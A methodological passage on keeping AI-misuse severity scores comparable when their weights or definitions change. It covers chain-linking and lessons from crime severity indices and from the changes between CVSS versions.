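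Price indices face the same difficulty because what people buy changes. An index with base-period weights tracks the cost of what people bought at the start, and one with current-period weights tracks the cost of what they buy now, so the two can show different inflation from the same prices. In a severity score, the base-period weights reflect the builder's standards at the start, and the current weights reflect today's. The average rose by 5.3 percent with the base-period weights and by 10.1 percent with the current ones.

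Chain-linking lets an index change its weights without a jump. It takes three steps.

1. Score the period of the change under both sets of weights, which gives 45.8 and 46.8.
2. Divide the old result by the new one. The linking factor is 45.8 ÷ 46.8, or 0.979.
3. Score later periods with the new weights only, and multiply each average by the factor.

If the third period has averages of 4.4, 6.0 and 3.5, the new weights give a score of 48.5, which the linking factor reduces to 47.5. The series is then 43.5, 45.8, 47.5. Without the factor, the last rise would be 2.7 points instead of 1.7.

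A linked series can drift, however. Suppose the third period instead has the same averages as the first. The new weights give 42.5, and the linked value is 41.6, so severity seems to have fallen 1.9 points since the first period even though the cases are just as severe. Linked averages are also no longer on the same scale as individual scores, so the tier cut-offs don't apply to them. Linking doesn't suit the share of cases in a tier either, because multiplying a share by a factor can push it above 100 percent.

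For a misuse score, I would therefore re-score whenever the ratings exist and link only when they don't.

 Keeping three ratings per case costs almost nothing, so a developer that starts now should rarely need to link.

### How crime severity indices handle it

Statistical offices have faced this problem for years because they weight crimes by severity and have to update the weights. Canada has a Crime Severity Index, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has a Crime Severity Score for England and Wales.

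| | Canada | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an offence | Share of convictions that lead to prison × average sentence in days | The same, plus community orders and fines converted into days |
| Source | Five years of court sentencing data | Five years of court sentencing data |
| Revision | Every five years | Planned for every five years; updated in 2021 |
| Past values after a revision | Unchanged, with later values linked to them | Recomputed with the new weights |

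Canada's Crime Severity Index gives murder a weight of over 8,200 and property theft a weight of 29 (Moreau, *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index*). ONS (2016) converts fines into days in prison at £88 a day, so a £440 fine counts as five days. It also published the full list of weights so that police analysts could reproduce the results for their own areas.

Babyak and colleagues considered updating the Canadian weights every year. National results hardly differed from those with five-year updates, but every movement in the index would have mixed a change in crime with a change in weights, so they chose five-year updates to limit this mixing. They also doubled the weights for robbery, homicide, assault and weapons offences in a simulation, and the trend still depended mainly on the number of crimes. AI misuse changes faster than sentencing, so a builder may want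 to revise the weights every year or two. The builder should fix the dates in advance, so that no one can time a revision to produce a convenient trend.

Like the one above, Canada's linking factor comes from scoring one year's crime counts under both sets of weights. It gives a single series from 1998 to 2025, with 2006 set at 100. Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026) reports the latest value as 75.01. Statistics Canada revises each year's data once, a year after release, and then freezes them. These revisions have been upward in each of the past ten years, by 0.52 percent on average. A misuse score could handle late evidence the same way, with a single scheduled revision.

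Old weights can be useful even after newer ones exist. Pina-Sánchez, Roberts and Bild (2026), in *Plotting Sentence Severity and Crime Seriousness*, asked whether sentences in England and Wales grew harsher between 2004 and 2024 because courts were dealing with worse crimes. They applied the same ONS weights, based on sentences from 2011 to 2015, to every year. If they had updated the weights each year, longer sentences would have made the crimes look more serious. With fixed weights, a changing mix of offences explained much of the increase for drug offences and for criminal damage and arson, but not for sexual offences.

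Misuse scores have the same problem. Investigators who have spent a year on AI-run attacks may give more weight to the model's contribution because they have seen so many of these attacks. Scoring both years with the later weights is legitimate, but the builder should also show the scores under the earlier weights, so that readers can distinguish a change in misuse from a change in investigators' concerns.

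Definitions change as well as weights. In 2018 Canadian police began to count a reported incident as a crime unless credible evidence showed that it hadn't happened. The rate of the most common category of sexual assault rose by 7 percent in 2019, but Statistics Canada estimated in *Police-reported crime increases in 2019* (2020) that it would have risen by about 3 percent under the old standards. Publishing both figures is a good model for a developer that changes an anchor.

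ONS keeps earlier versions of its data file online, 14 so far, each with the date it was replaced. But it gives the same reason for every replacement, "Scheduled update/revision", so a reader can't tell from the list which one brought in new weights. A version number and a one-line note would make this clear.

### What happened when CVSS changed

CVSS 4.0 kept version 3.1's scale of 0 to 10, with high starting at 7.0 and critical at 9.0, but changed the method for calculating scores.

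CVSS version 3.1 calculates one figure for how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and one for the damage, adds them, and caps the result at 10. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 3.1 kept the formulas of version 3.0 and only clarified the definitions, in the hope that raters would agree more often. Scores can still change when the formulas stay the same, because raters work from the new definitions.

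CVSS version 4.0 sorts flaws into groups and takes the score from a lookup table rather than a formula like version 3.1's, as CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, explains. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers used experts' comparisons to rank the groups, then fitted the groups in each severity band into that band's range of scores. A 7.8 is therefore a position in a ranking under version 4.0 but a sum under version 3.1, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

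INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores one flaw in the software platform Node.js under both versions of CVSS. The scores differ by almost two points, about the width of the "high" severity band.

The earlier move from CVSS version 2 to version 3 shows that a new method can shift thousands of ratings. For 3,862 flaws disclosed in 2016, Cisco found an average score of 6.5 under version 2 and 7.4 under version 3. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) covers the whole US vulnerability database. The share of flaws rated low severity fell from 8.25 percent under version 2 to less than 2 percent under version 3, and the majority rating changed from medium to high or critical.

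Only a minority of the flaws had official version 3 scores, so the researchers used a model to predict the rest. When every flaw was scored with the same version, the share of critical flaws fell over the years. A chart that switched from version 2 to version 3 partway through would have shown severity jumping upward. If old misuse cases lack a rating that a new version of the score needs, predicting it is a fallback, though the model's errors then become part of the trend.

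Some analysts still mix versions. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, charted severity by year using the newest CVSS version available for each flaw. It found a slight dip in critical flaws in 2024 and 2025. Version 4.0 came out in late 2023, so newer flaws are more likely to have a version 4.0 score, and the dip could come from the flaws themselves or from the change of version. Plotting a separate line for each version would help distinguish the two causes.

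The US database retired version 2 more carefully. NVD stopped producing version 2 scores on 13 July 2022 but kept all existing ones, so anyone can still compare old flaws on the scale analysts used at the time.
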